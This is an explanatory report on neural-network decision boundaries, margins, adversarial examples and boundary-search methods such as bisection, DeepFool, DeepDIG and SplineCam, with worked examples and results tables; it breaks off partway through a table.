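# Decision boundaries of neural networks and what they show about safety-critical behaviour

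## What a decision boundary is

In machine learning, a decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's top two classes tie. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "cat", "dog" or "horse" for a photograph. A small enough change to an input leaves its class the same unless the input is on the boundary, where even a tiny change may alter it. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Researchers locate a network's boundary mainly to learn where the network fails, but they also use boundary points to train smaller networks and to test systems such as driving software.

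A neural classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. A further step usually turns the logits into probabilities, but it preserves their order and so never changes which class is picked. All the inputs assigned to a given class make up its decision region, and the decision boundary separates the regions. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that could alter its class.

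In formulas, let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be an input of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and let fᵢ(x) be the logit of class i. Then:

- the decision region of class i is the set of x with fᵢ(x) > fₖ(x) for every other class k;
- the boundary between classes i and j is the set of x with fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) and fₖ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x) for every other class k;
- the margin of x is the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r lies on the boundary, where ‖r‖ is the length of the change r.

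Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between i and j only by the equality of their logits, which is enough for two classes. With three or more, the extra condition that no other logit is higher matters. If the logits are 5, 5 and 9, the first two classes tie, but the network predicts the third, and the prediction does not change at that point. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define essentially the set that satisfies both conditions, but without using logits. In their definition, a point is on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two inputs with different predicted classes. This definition also works for a system that returns only a label.

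### A linear example

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and inputs of just two numbers. Let the logits be f_A(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 4 and f_B(x) = −x₁ + x₂ + 6. Only their difference matters for the decision:

g(x) = f_A(x) − f_B(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10.

The network predicts class A where g is positive and class B where g is negative. The boundary, where g is zero, is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10.

At the point (4, 2) the score g is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the class is A. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weight vector (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Each unit of distance in this direction lowers the score by 5, so the score reaches 0 after 10/5 = 2 units, and this distance is the margin. Subtracting the step 2 × (3/5, 4/5) = (1.2, 1.6) from (4, 2) gives the nearest boundary point, (2.8, 0.4), where g is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0 and both logits equal 3.6.

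For any linear classifier, with any number of inputs, the distance to the boundary between two classes is likewise the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest result from comparing the winning class with each of the others. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the formula in this form. Some authors use "margin" for the difference between the logits (10 in the example) rather than the distance (2). The logit difference alone doesn't show how far an input is from the boundary, since multiplying every weight and constant by a hundred would multiply the difference by a hundred without moving the boundary.

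The answer also depends on how distance is measured. Much of the literature uses the largest change to any single coordinate instead of straight-line length. Lowering both coordinates by one unit each lowers g by 3 + 4 = 7, so by this measure (4, 2) is 10/7, or about 1.43, from the boundary.

### Why the calculation fails for a deep network

The example works because the weights (3, 4) apply everywhere. In a deep network, one with many layers, the direction in which the score falls fastest and the rate at which it falls both change from place to place, so the boundary bends.

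This holds even for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear inside each of a very large number of cells in the input space, but its slope changes from cell to cell. For example, suppose the score is g(x) = 3x − 6 − 2·max(0, x − 3). At x = 4 the score is 4 and the slope is 1, so the linear recipe puts the boundary 4 units away, at x = 0. But below x = 3 the slope is 3, so the score reaches zero at x = 2, and the true margin is 2, half the calculated one. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the recipe is reliable when the boundary it predicts is no farther away than the edge of the input's own cell. In this example the edge is 1 unit away and the predicted boundary is 4 units away, so the guarantee does not apply. Practical methods such as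 DeepFool repeat the linear step from each new point and give an approximate answer.

The whole space is too large to search. Burfitt and colleagues point out that a grid with 100 positions along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100ⁿ in n dimensions. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

Better search methods seem to face a fundamental limit. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network assigns a different class to some input within a given distance of a given input is NP-complete. No known method for such problems stays fast as the problem grows, although a proposed solution can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network once. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, and in general there is probably no proof that can be checked quickly.

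Approximating the margin is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, at least when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For a million neurons, that factor is about 14.

These are worst-case results, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* shows that the exact margin can be computed for some inputs. But Paiton and colleagues, working with ordinary image classifiers in 2026, still regard the exact solution as infeasible for deep networks and report upper bounds. The distance to a boundary point found by a search is only an upper bound on the margin, because a nearer boundary point may exist.

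### Input space and representation space

There is one place in a deep network where the linear recipe does hold. Write h(x) for the activations of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. In the usual design each logit is a weighted sum of them, fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ, so classes i and j tie where

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0.

This boundary is flat in the representation space of the last hidden layer (the space of these activations), and computing the distance to it takes one division. Any curvature of the boundary in input space comes from h, which maps inputs to activations.

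Margins in representation space measure something different from margins in input space. The nearest boundary point in representation space may not correspond to any input, and a large distance there may correspond to a very small change in pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that computer vision researchers often use the distance between a network's internal features to approximate how different two images look to a person. They argued that this practice is clearly flawed if two images that people cannot tell apart can fall in different classes.

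### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Many such pairs of images exist. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. It lies close to a correctly classified input, just across the boundary.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that class. They succeeded for every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. The image classifier AlexNet classified one set of altered photographs, all hard to tell from the originals, as "ostrich".

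The most informative part of the experiment compared adversarial changes with random noise. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. So the boundary was very close in some directions but far away in typical ones. A fair share of the adversarial examples also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, which suggests that separately trained networks have boundaries in similar places.

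Szegedy and colleagues pictured these inputs as rare "pockets" in the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, which applies even to the earlier linear classifier. If every coordinate shifts by a small amount ε against the sign of its weight, the score drops by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is εmn for n inputs with average weight size m. For an image of 150,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the score falls by 10.5. That is enough to wipe out the score of 10 in the worked example. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel one another. On this account, these inputs exist mainly because the input space has so many dimensions, and a perfectly flat boundary does not prevent them.

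Adversarial training is the most direct countermeasure: during training, one keeps generating adversarial examples against the current network and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by changing the loss, the measure of error J that training reduces, to

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε·sign(∇J(x))),

where ∇J(x) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The second term is thus the error on a deliberately worsened copy of the input. On handwritten digits the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size did almost nothing, leaving the error between 86% and 91%.

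The 17.9% figure calls for caution because the test examples came from the same one-step method as the training examples, and the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes in its taxonomy of attacks that published defences have often looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, though it notes that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. This does not always happen, since ordinary accuracy rose slightly in the digit experiment. Paiton and colleagues find that adversarial training pushes the boundary away from real inputs and flattens it.

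### Why the boundary matters for safety

According to Paiton and colleagues, a classifier can be described "entirely" in terms of its boundaries. This is true of its decisions, once one knows which class each region belongs to. Boundaries interest people who have to judge whether a network is safe to use, because any disturbance that changes the network's answer has to move the input across a boundary. NIST cites an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier then misread them. A change to the image of an unaltered sign cannot cause a misreading if it is smaller than the image's margin.

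But the boundary does not show which decisions are correct. Swapping the names of the two outputs of a flawless cat-and-dog classifier leaves the boundary and every margin unchanged but makes every answer wrong. Burfitt and colleagues write that the boundary's structure entirely determines a classifier's performance, but this is true only given the correct labels, which come from elsewhere. A small margin is also not a fault in itself. A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should lie near the boundary. The sticker attack counts as a failure only because people know that the object is still the same road sign.

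### Origins of the subject

The first sustained use of decision boundaries was to reduce the number of measurements a classifier needs, rather than to attack it. In the early 1990s, Chulhee Lee and David Landgrebe at Purdue University were classifying crops from measurements in dozens of spectral bands and wanted to use fewer numbers per sample. Moving an input parallel to a flat boundary never changes its class, while moving it straight towards the boundary eventually does. *Feature Extraction Based On Decision Boundaries* (Lee and Landgrebe, 1993) proves that a direction is useless for telling the classes apart if it is parallel to the boundary at every point, and useful if it is perpendicular to the boundary at even one point. When they separated winter wheat from unknown crops, the best single direction gave 93.4% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for twenty directions. They also noticed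 that only the part of the boundary near the bulk of the data matters much for classification, and called it the effective decision boundary.

Their longer report, *Feature Extraction and Classification Algorithms for High Dimensional Data* (1993), extended the method to neural networks. It defines the boundary as the inputs where the network's two outputs are equal. It states that no formula expresses this boundary, and finds points on it by moving along the line between two samples of different classes. On another crop problem, three directions gave about 92.2% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for all seventeen original features. Woo and Lee (2017) later applied the technique to deep networks.

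Research on adversarial examples developed separately. By 2004, researchers had shown that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many papers date the field from the deep-network results of 2013 and 2014, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call a misconception. Those later results showed that the best image classifiers of the day had the same weakness, with changes that people could not see. Researchers then turned from the attacks to the decision boundary that the attacks cross. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, for instance, argued for examining the neighbourhood around an input in more directions and at greater distances.

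*Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi and Tang, 2020), a two-page paper, studies the boundary itself and sets out two problems. The first is to generate borderline instances, which are inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary and still resemble real samples. Older techniques do not readily produce them. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and an adversarial example is usually the original picture with a faint pattern added. The second problem is to learn something about the network from borderline instances, since a single one shows only that two logits tie at one point.

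## How points on the boundary are found

It is easy to find an input where two classes tie, but much harder to find the one nearest to a given input, or one that looks like a real photograph. Researchers have designed most search methods for one of these two harder tasks.

### Bisection

Bisection starts from two inputs that the network puts in different classes. The class must change somewhere on the straight segment between them. The method checks the midpoint, keeps a half whose ends still differ in class, and repeats until the scores for the two classes are equal to within a chosen tolerance.

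For example, suppose a classifier of two numbers has the score g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4 and predicts class A where g is positive and class B where it is negative. The boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin. A search for a point on it can start from (3, 0), in class A, and (0, 0), in class B. The midpoint (1.5, 0) is in class B, so the search continues between x₁ = 1.5 and x₁ = 3. The next midpoints are at 2.25 (A), 1.875 (B) and 2.0625 (A). Ten checks shrink the interval from 3 units to about 0.003.

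Bisection also works on a system that returns only a label, since it can stop when the segment is short enough. But the boundary point it finds depends on the second input. With (0, 1.5) in place of (0, 0), the search from (3, 0) ends near (1.93, 0.54), which is 1.2 units from (3, 0), although the nearest boundary point, (2, 0), is only 1 unit away. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one crossing and does not detect the others.

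For this reason, researchers mostly use bisection as part of other methods. Paiton and colleagues, for example, first look for directions in which the boundary is close and then bisect along random mixtures of those directions.

### DeepFool

DeepFool chooses its own direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the linear recipe repeatedly. At the current input, the algorithm replaces the network with a linear function that has the same score and slope there, jumps to the boundary of that linear function, and starts again from where it lands. With two classes, each step is

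x_new = x − g(x)·∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²,

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists the slope of g along each coordinate. As in the linear case, the length of the step is the size of the score divided by the slope, which here is the length of the gradient.

For the circle, the gradient at (x₁, x₂) is (2x₁, 2x₂). At (3, 0) the score is 5 and the slope is 6, so the first step is 5/6 = 0.833 long and reaches (2.167, 0). There the score is 0.694 and the slope is 4.333, so the second step is 0.160 long and reaches (2.006, 0). A third step reaches about (2.00001, 0), close to the true boundary at (2, 0).

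These steps approach the boundary but never cross it. The score gets less steep towards the boundary, so a step based on the slope at the current point always falls a little short. DeepFool stops only when the class changes, which in this case might never happen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the algorithm often converges to a point on the boundary in this way, so they multiply the total change by 1.02. In the example, the total change after two steps is 0.994. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives 1.013, which puts the input at 1.987, inside class B.

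Starting inside the circle produces the opposite error. At (1, 0) the score is −3 and the slope is 2, so the first step is 1.5 long and lands at (2.5, 0), past the boundary. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops and gives a distance of 1.5, or 1.53 with the extra 2%, but the true margin is 1. Bisecting the segment between the start and end points would correct this particular error.

With more than two classes, DeepFool divides the gap between the winning logit and each other logit by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the class with the smallest result. With two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeated linear approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as greedy, because it takes the step that looks best each time without revising earlier ones, and don't claim that it finds the smallest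 change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also notes the lack of any guarantee, but calls the method very effective in practice.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison on the same trained networks shows how much the search method matters. On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image (treated as a list of numbers). The method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, against about one second for DeepFool. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues averaged 12%. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network, DeepFool averaged 0.19% and the one-step method 4.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-step method, because it used a single step size for all images, large enough to make the network misclassify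 90% of them. Still, the one-step method alone would have made GoogLeNet seem about 25 times as robust as DeepFool showed it to be.

A weak search can also lead researchers to misjudge whether a defence works. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on one-step adversarial examples, DeepFool showed that the network was less robust after the first extra pass through the data. The one-step measure did not show that loss and overstated the effect of the training.

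### DeepDIG

DeepFool produces ordinary adversarial examples, which usually lie slightly past the boundary. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduces DeepDIG (Deep Decision boundary Instance Generation) to generate borderline instances. DeepDIG takes a trained network f and two classes, s and t, and works in three stages.

The first stage trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. This autoencoder, A₁, receives real inputs x of class s and learns to minimise

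L₁ = Σ ( ‖x − A₁(x)‖² + α·CE(f(A₁(x)), t) ).

The first term keeps the rebuilt input close to the original. The second, the cross-entropy CE, is small when f gives class t a high probability. The constant α balances the two terms, and Karimi and colleagues chose 0.8 after checking how often the method worked and how the images looked. The result, y = A₁(x), resembles class s, but f assigns it to class t.

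The second stage trains another autoencoder of the same design, A₂, to push these outputs back across the boundary:

L₂ = Σ ( ‖y − A₂(y)‖² + α·CE(f(A₂(y)), s) ).

The output z = A₂(y) is in class s again. The points y and z look alike and lie close to the boundary on opposite sides.

The third stage bisects between z and y until the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001. If a midpoint falls in a third class, the search fails for that pair, so no third class outscores s and t in a successful result. Karimi and colleagues run the procedure in both directions, because an instance that starts as trousers still looks like trousers at the boundary with "pullover".

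They tested DeepDIG on two networks for each of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also bisected directly between real training images, pairing each image either at random or with the nearest image of the other class in representation space. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which bisection succeeded, as a range over the two networks.

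| Collection and classes | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 2 | 98.7–99.2 | 48.5–79.3 | 22.5–86.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trouser and pullover | 93.2–98.9 | 16.0–30.6 | 8.4–33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, car and bird | 70.6–73.7 | 12.1–14.0 | 13.6–38.5 |

Karimi and colleagues attribute the difference to third classes. A long segment between two unrelated images can easily pass through a third class, while the short segment between y and z is less likely to. Even so, more than a quarter of the pairs failed on CIFAR-10.

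The success rate measures only how often the search ended at a tie. Karimi and colleagues relied on visual inspection to judge whether the results resembled real images, and found the digits and clothes indistinguishable from real ones. On CIFAR-10 the autoencoders lost the colours, but the cars and birds remained recognisable. Bisecting between real images produced overlays, such as a pullover with trousers showing through. Testers of driving software instead find realistic boundary inputs by searching through the settings of an image generator.

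#### The two complexity measures

Karimi and colleagues then used the borderline instances to measure how complicated a boundary is. For the input space, they place m points along the segment between two borderline instances and count how often the class changes from one point to the next. They divide this count by m and average over many pairs to get their measure, IDC. A value of 0.037 means an average of 3.7 changes per hundred points.

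IDC detects a boundary that weaves back and forth, but not one that bends steadily. In the earlier example, a segment between two points of the circle lies entirely inside it, so IDC would be close to zero. The value also depends on m, since adding points to an already densely sampled segment adds few new class changes, so only values computed with the same m are comparable.

The measure for representation space, EDC, has two parts. Both use a linear support vector machine trained on the network's internal activations for the training images. This classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a gap as possible. EDC1 is the average distance from this boundary, scaled to run from 0 to 1. EDC2 is the classifier's accuracy, where the correct class of a borderline instance is the class it started from.

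| Network | IDC | EDC1, test images | EDC1, borderline | EDC2, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 39.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 58.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 37.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 38.5% |

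The EDC1 result is the clearest. Borderline instances lie three to nine times closer to the flat boundary than ordinary test images do, so inputs at the decision boundary in input space are also near the boundary in representation space.

EDC2 is harder to interpret. Karimi and colleagues say in one place that a higher value means a more complex boundary and in another that a lower value does, and only the second reading fits their results. Accuracy is also a problematic measure here, because neither class is correct at a tie. A value far from 50% probably shows mainly that the support vector machine's boundary is in a slightly different place from the network's. On ordinary test images, the support vector machine's accuracy was about 99% or higher for all six networks.

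On the two simpler collections, the convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, had about twice the IDC of the fully connected ones. Karimi and colleagues also report that a high IDC goes with a low EDC2, both across the six networks and across all 45 pairs of digits in one MNIST network. For the digit 0, the most complex boundary was with 9 and the least complex with 5, which makes sense given their shapes. GoogLeNet had a slightly higher IDC than ResNet, and they suggest this is due to an excessive number of parameters. That explanation is less convincing, because they report about 6 million parameters for GoogLeNet and about 21 million for ResNet.

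### Exact boundaries on a slice

For ReLU networks and others built from linear pieces, one can compute part of the boundary exactly, without search. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does this on a plane through the input space, such as the one through three training images.

Their algorithm starts with a polygon on that plane. Each neuron in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. Inside one cell the first layer is linear, so each neuron in the second layer also switches along a straight line, though the line changes direction at the edge of the cell. The algorithm cuts every cell again and continues through the layers. By the end the whole network is linear in each cell, and any points where two classes tie form a line segment. These segments together make up the boundary on the slice,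 exact up to the computer's rounding. The method doesn't apply directly to networks with smoothly curved activation functions. In one network that used sines and cosines, Humayun and colleagues replaced these functions with versions made of straight pieces.

Slices are restricted to two dimensions because the number of cells grows rapidly with dimension. On a plane, n straight lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 cells, or about half a million for a thousand neurons in one layer. In ten dimensions, a thousand flat cuts can make more than 10²³. Even on a plane, Humayun and colleagues needed 134 seconds to find 132,000 cells for a one-layer network with a thousand neurons, and about seven minutes to find only 1,000 cells for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves efficient methods for higher-dimensional slices to future research.

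The inputs found this way are certain to be on the boundary, but each is a weighted mixture of the images that define the plane. Some are still informative. On a slice through digit images, some points on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the network's boundary was in the wrong place.

A slice can also miss the boundary. Humayun and colleagues followed a classifier of two cat breeds through training, and on one slice the boundary moved out of view between the 100th and 150th passes through the data. The boundary could still have been close to the images in any of the thousands of directions outside the slice, so its absence from the slice doesn't show that the images had become safe from misclassification.

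### What two-dimensional maps distort

A slice at least preserves distances. Many pictures of decision boundaries are instead projections, which map the whole input space onto two dimensions. Paiton and colleagues point out that different inputs can then appear at the same point, distances between inputs change, and the original input can't be recovered from its position. According to *DeepView* (2019), which introduced one such method, an unguided projection of a high-dimensional decision function would lose a drastic amount of information.

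A projection places each training input as a dot on a map, but it doesn't provide a way to turn other points on the map back into inputs. Decision maps try to solve this with a second function, called an inverse projection, which assigns an input to every pixel, including those between the dots. The classifier labels these inputs, and each pixel takes the colour of its input's class, so a boundary appears wherever two colours meet.

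In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2024), Wang and Telea examined which inputs such a map covers. For flowers described by three measurements, they could draw the whole input space and the map's inputs inside it. The map's inputs formed a thin sheet, and the boundary on the map was the line where that sheet cut the real boundary. The map gave no information about inputs off the sheet.

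They found the same in higher dimensions by counting how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation among neighbouring inputs. For real digit images, the average was 53 directions. For the inputs corresponding to the map's pixels, the number was 2 almost everywhere with two of the three mapping methods, and only slightly more with DeepView. The figure for the digits depends on the estimation method, and their later study put it at about 20, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

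That later study, Wang and Telea's *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, covers six methods and shows that a map can misrepresent a boundary's shape as well as be incomplete. DeepView and one other method drew jagged boundaries for classifiers whose real boundaries are smooth, because the sheet was crumpled. When one class in a decision tree had two separate regions, none of the six maps showed them as separate. If the sheet is crumpled, a small change to the classifier can also change the map a great deal.

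*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the sheet. It stores 16 numbers for each image that capture what the projection discarded, and adjusting these numbers pulls the sheet towards a chosen image. Each view is still a sheet, but the user can move it through the input space to see regions that a fixed map never reaches. The demonstration edits pictures of animal faces, so it is still unclear how much the method would help people study classifiers.

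### Upper and lower bounds on the margin

All of these searches give only an upper bound on the margin. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses the distance found by DeepFool as such a bound. Researchers also offer boundary points, called flip points, as explanations of single decisions. When someone describes a flip point as the nearest, a closer one may still exist.

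A search can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, by Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, reports several standard attacks on a digit classifier. For one image of a 1, an attack called BIM found its nearest error 13.118 units away. The researchers then drew 1,000 new images from the range of BIM's results, but changed fewer pixels. All were within 9.124 units of the original, and the network misclassified 78% of them. BIM had therefore overstated the margin by at least 44%. This is partly because this version of BIM limits the largest change to any one pixel rather than the straight-line distance. People who quote the distance of an adversarial example do not always check which measure the search was minimising.

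A lower bound requires a proof that the class stays the same everywhere within some distance r. Formal verification looks for such a proof by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once instead of testing them one by one. In the earlier one-input ReLU example, g(x) = 3x − 6 − 2·max(0, x − 3), the score at x = 4 is 4 and the true margin is 2. DeepFool would jump from there to x = 0, find that the class had changed, and give an upper bound of 4 before the extra 2%. Bisecting between 0 and 4 would lower this bound to 2.

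For the lower bound, consider every x between 4 − r and 4 + r. The part 3x − 6 is at least 6 − 3r, and max(0, x − 3) is at most 1 + r. The score is therefore at least

(6 − 3r) − 2(1 + r) = 4 − 5r,

which is positive whenever r is below 0.8. So no input closer than 0.8 can change the class, and without knowing the answer one could say that the margin is between 0.8 and 2.

The lower bound is loose because the calculation combines the smallest x in one term with the largest x in the other, and no single input can be both. Treating the two states of the ReLU separately removes the problem. Where x is 3 or more, the score equals x and is positive. Where x is below 3, the score equals 3x − 6, which is positive when x is above 2. The lower bound is then exactly 2, which equals the upper bound. But each neuron that could be in either state doubles the number of cases, and fifty such neurons can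 produce about a quadrillion. Verification methods for larger networks therefore have to use looser bounds or rule out most of the cases.

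## How near the boundary lies to real inputs, and how it bends

Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment showed that image classifiers tolerate a great deal of random noise but fail under tiny, well-chosen changes. A perfectly flat boundary is enough to explain this when the input has thousands of dimensions, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, so the boundary need not have thin spikes or scattered pockets close to the images.

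### Random directions and the shortest one

Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary and moves a distance t in a random direction. Only the part of the movement that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer. A direction in d dimensions is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and each number is typically about 1/√d in size. The image therefore gets about t/√d closer, and has to travel about r√d to cross.

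For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the shortest change that alters the class has length 0.1, a change in a typical random direction needs a length of about 5.5. In two dimensions the factor is only 1.4, so drawings on paper are a poor guide. The factor varies with direction. About a third of random lines through the image cross the boundary within 55 times the shortest distance, and half cross it within 82 times.

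Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for linear classifiers and extended it to boundaries that bend very gently. They also showed that if an attacker can combine m randomly drawn directions in any way, the shortest successful change is about √(d/m) margins long. When m is 1% of d, that is ten margins. On four networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), the measured distances were 4% to 10% above this prediction on average. In one photograph, the attacker's directions were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random places and sizes. A combination of them made the network label the photograph "pineapple", though it looked unchanged.

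The extension to bent boundaries assumes that they bend very little. With 1% of the dimensions, the boundary may bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is 500 times the margin. The good fit on real networks suggests, but doesn't prove, that their boundaries are nearly flat close to real images.

The same reasoning works in reverse, from errors under noise to the margin. Suppose someone adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. For a flat boundary, the margin must then be

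r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the margin is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54, about 24 times as much.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that, for most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to what this formula predicts. For a photograph of a panda, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so considering only one wrong class can greatly overestimate the margin.

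For a given error rate in noise, an error region lies as far as possible from a typical noisy image when its edge is flat. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere, where even a small error rate forces errors to lie close to most points, whatever the classifier. A larger margin therefore usually requires fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues found one exception, an adversarially trained digit classifier that withstood small changes better but did no better in noise. They attributed this to a boundary that was far from flat.

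### How margins change during training

These results relate one distance to another, but they do not explain how the boundary comes to lie so close to images. In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues studied this question by training convolutional and fully connected networks and using DeepFool to measure the margins of 1,000 random images after each pass through the data. They report the same pattern for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though their graphs cover only the first two.

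Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped after the first pass and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. On Fashion-MNIST it was still falling after 40 passes. Training and test images had nearly the same margins throughout. As the margins shrank, the networks became more accurate but easier to mislead.

Mickisch and colleagues rejected two explanations for the shrinking margins. They ruled out overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the training images, because it should have lowered accuracy on test images, and the margins shrank while test error was still falling. They also rejected the idea that the networks were too small to combine high accuracy with large margins, because the same architectures kept much larger margins when half of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples. These were made with PGD,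 an attack that takes many small steps in the direction of growing error. With this training, the average margin declined only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it rose, and ended nearly twice as high as under ordinary training.

The argument against network size is convincing for MNIST, where the adversarially trained network also made almost no errors. It is weaker for harder images, where adversarial training often lowers accuracy, so size could still play a part.

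Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, under both kinds of training. The researchers attribute this to training penalising mistakes, which pulls the boundary towards them. Once the boundary has passed such an image, the image is classified correctly but has a tiny margin, which lowers the average. They think this explains only part of the decline. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) uses the term "evolutionary stalling" for a related hypothesis, that images stop influencing training once the network classifies them correctly, so the boundary stays just past them. This could explain why some margins remain small, but not why existing ones shrink.

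DeepFool gives only upper bounds on these margins, so part of the decline could come from networks becoming easier for it to search. The late decline may also not occur in every network. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) found that for a larger network, ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance to the boundary dropped in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further.

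### Fifty directions at once

A margin describes the boundary in a single direction. Paiton and colleagues extended the measurement to fifty directions at right angles to one another. For each image x, their search looks for a change δ that minimises

1/CE(x + δ) + c·‖δ‖,

where CE is the network's error on the correct class and c is a constant that the search tunes. The first term rewards a large error and the second a short change. The result must be misclassified, keep all pixel values in the permitted range, and be perpendicular to every direction already found. The first δ therefore points roughly to the nearest boundary, the next to the nearest one at a right angle to it, and so on.

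They ran this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after changes of different lengths.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
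|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
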